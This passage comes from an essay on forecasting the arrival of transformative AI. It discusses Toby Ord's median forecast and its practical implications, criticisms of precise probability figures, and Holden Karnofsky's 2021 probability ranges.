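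Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% range is 3 to 100 years. He suggests that simply mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable approach.

He draws several practical conclusions:

- Uncertainty does not entitle a government to pick the date it likes. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't just plan for the other 80%.
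- Waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is also a mistake, because by then only crude responses will be possible.
- Society should prepare somewhat more for early arrival than the probabilities alone suggest, since that is when it will be least ready. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be doing this too much.
- Plans for later dates should not depend on today's politicians, companies or technology. By 2035, for instance, China might be ahead in chips, or a financial crash might have ruined today's leading AI companies.
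- Slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, can still be worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

The advice about slow projects is useful because it shows how little a moderate chance of early arrival should change some plans. But it depends on his probabilities. Someone who gave transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving within five years would keep only 30% of the book's expected value and should probably do something else.

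Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker. It assumes that the people who disagree are about equally well informed, but some of them follow the evidence much more closely than others. Several of the forecasts he cites are from 2023, and the forecasters have since changed them. A forecaster should be only as uncertain as the evidence justifies, because an unnecessarily wide range throws away information. But the evidence does justify a wide range for dates decades away, and Ord's range is compatible with transformative AI arriving within the lifetimes of people alive today, since his median is 36 years before the average 30-year-old of today will die.

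### The case against precise numbers

Some critics think numbers like these do more harm than good. A figure such as 54% looks like a measurement, but another member of Epoch AI's staff could have got 33% or 69% by choosing different weights. Yudkowsky, who expects AI soon, says that "timing this stuff is just plain hard," however sound the model looks. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people think about the distant future in abstract terms, which makes them too confident in simple theories and prone to overlook practical difficulties.

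Forecasters can also lose credibility by giving a date. Ord expects many people to treat *AI 2027* as a failed prediction if 2027 passes without a transformation, even though its authors meant it as one plausible scenario.

One alternative is to give a range of acceptable probabilities. In 2021, Karnofsky gave both his own figure and the figures he could sympathize with:

| Date | Karnofsky's figure | Range he found reasonable |
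|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 40–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two thirds | one third to 80–90% |

Davidson's 13% for 2060 and 20% for 2100 are below the ranges for those years. This is further evidence that Karnofsky didn't regard the prior as a rival forecast, since he found Davidson's report useful but would have struggled to understand anyone who relied on it alone.

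Ranges show more accurately how rough the estimates are, and they are enough for many decisions. A government that would prepare for a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2060 doesn't need to know whether the chance is really 75%. But both of the later ranges include figures above and below 50%, so anyone who wants to say whether transformative AI will probably arrive in their lifetime has to decide which side of 50% the chance falls on.
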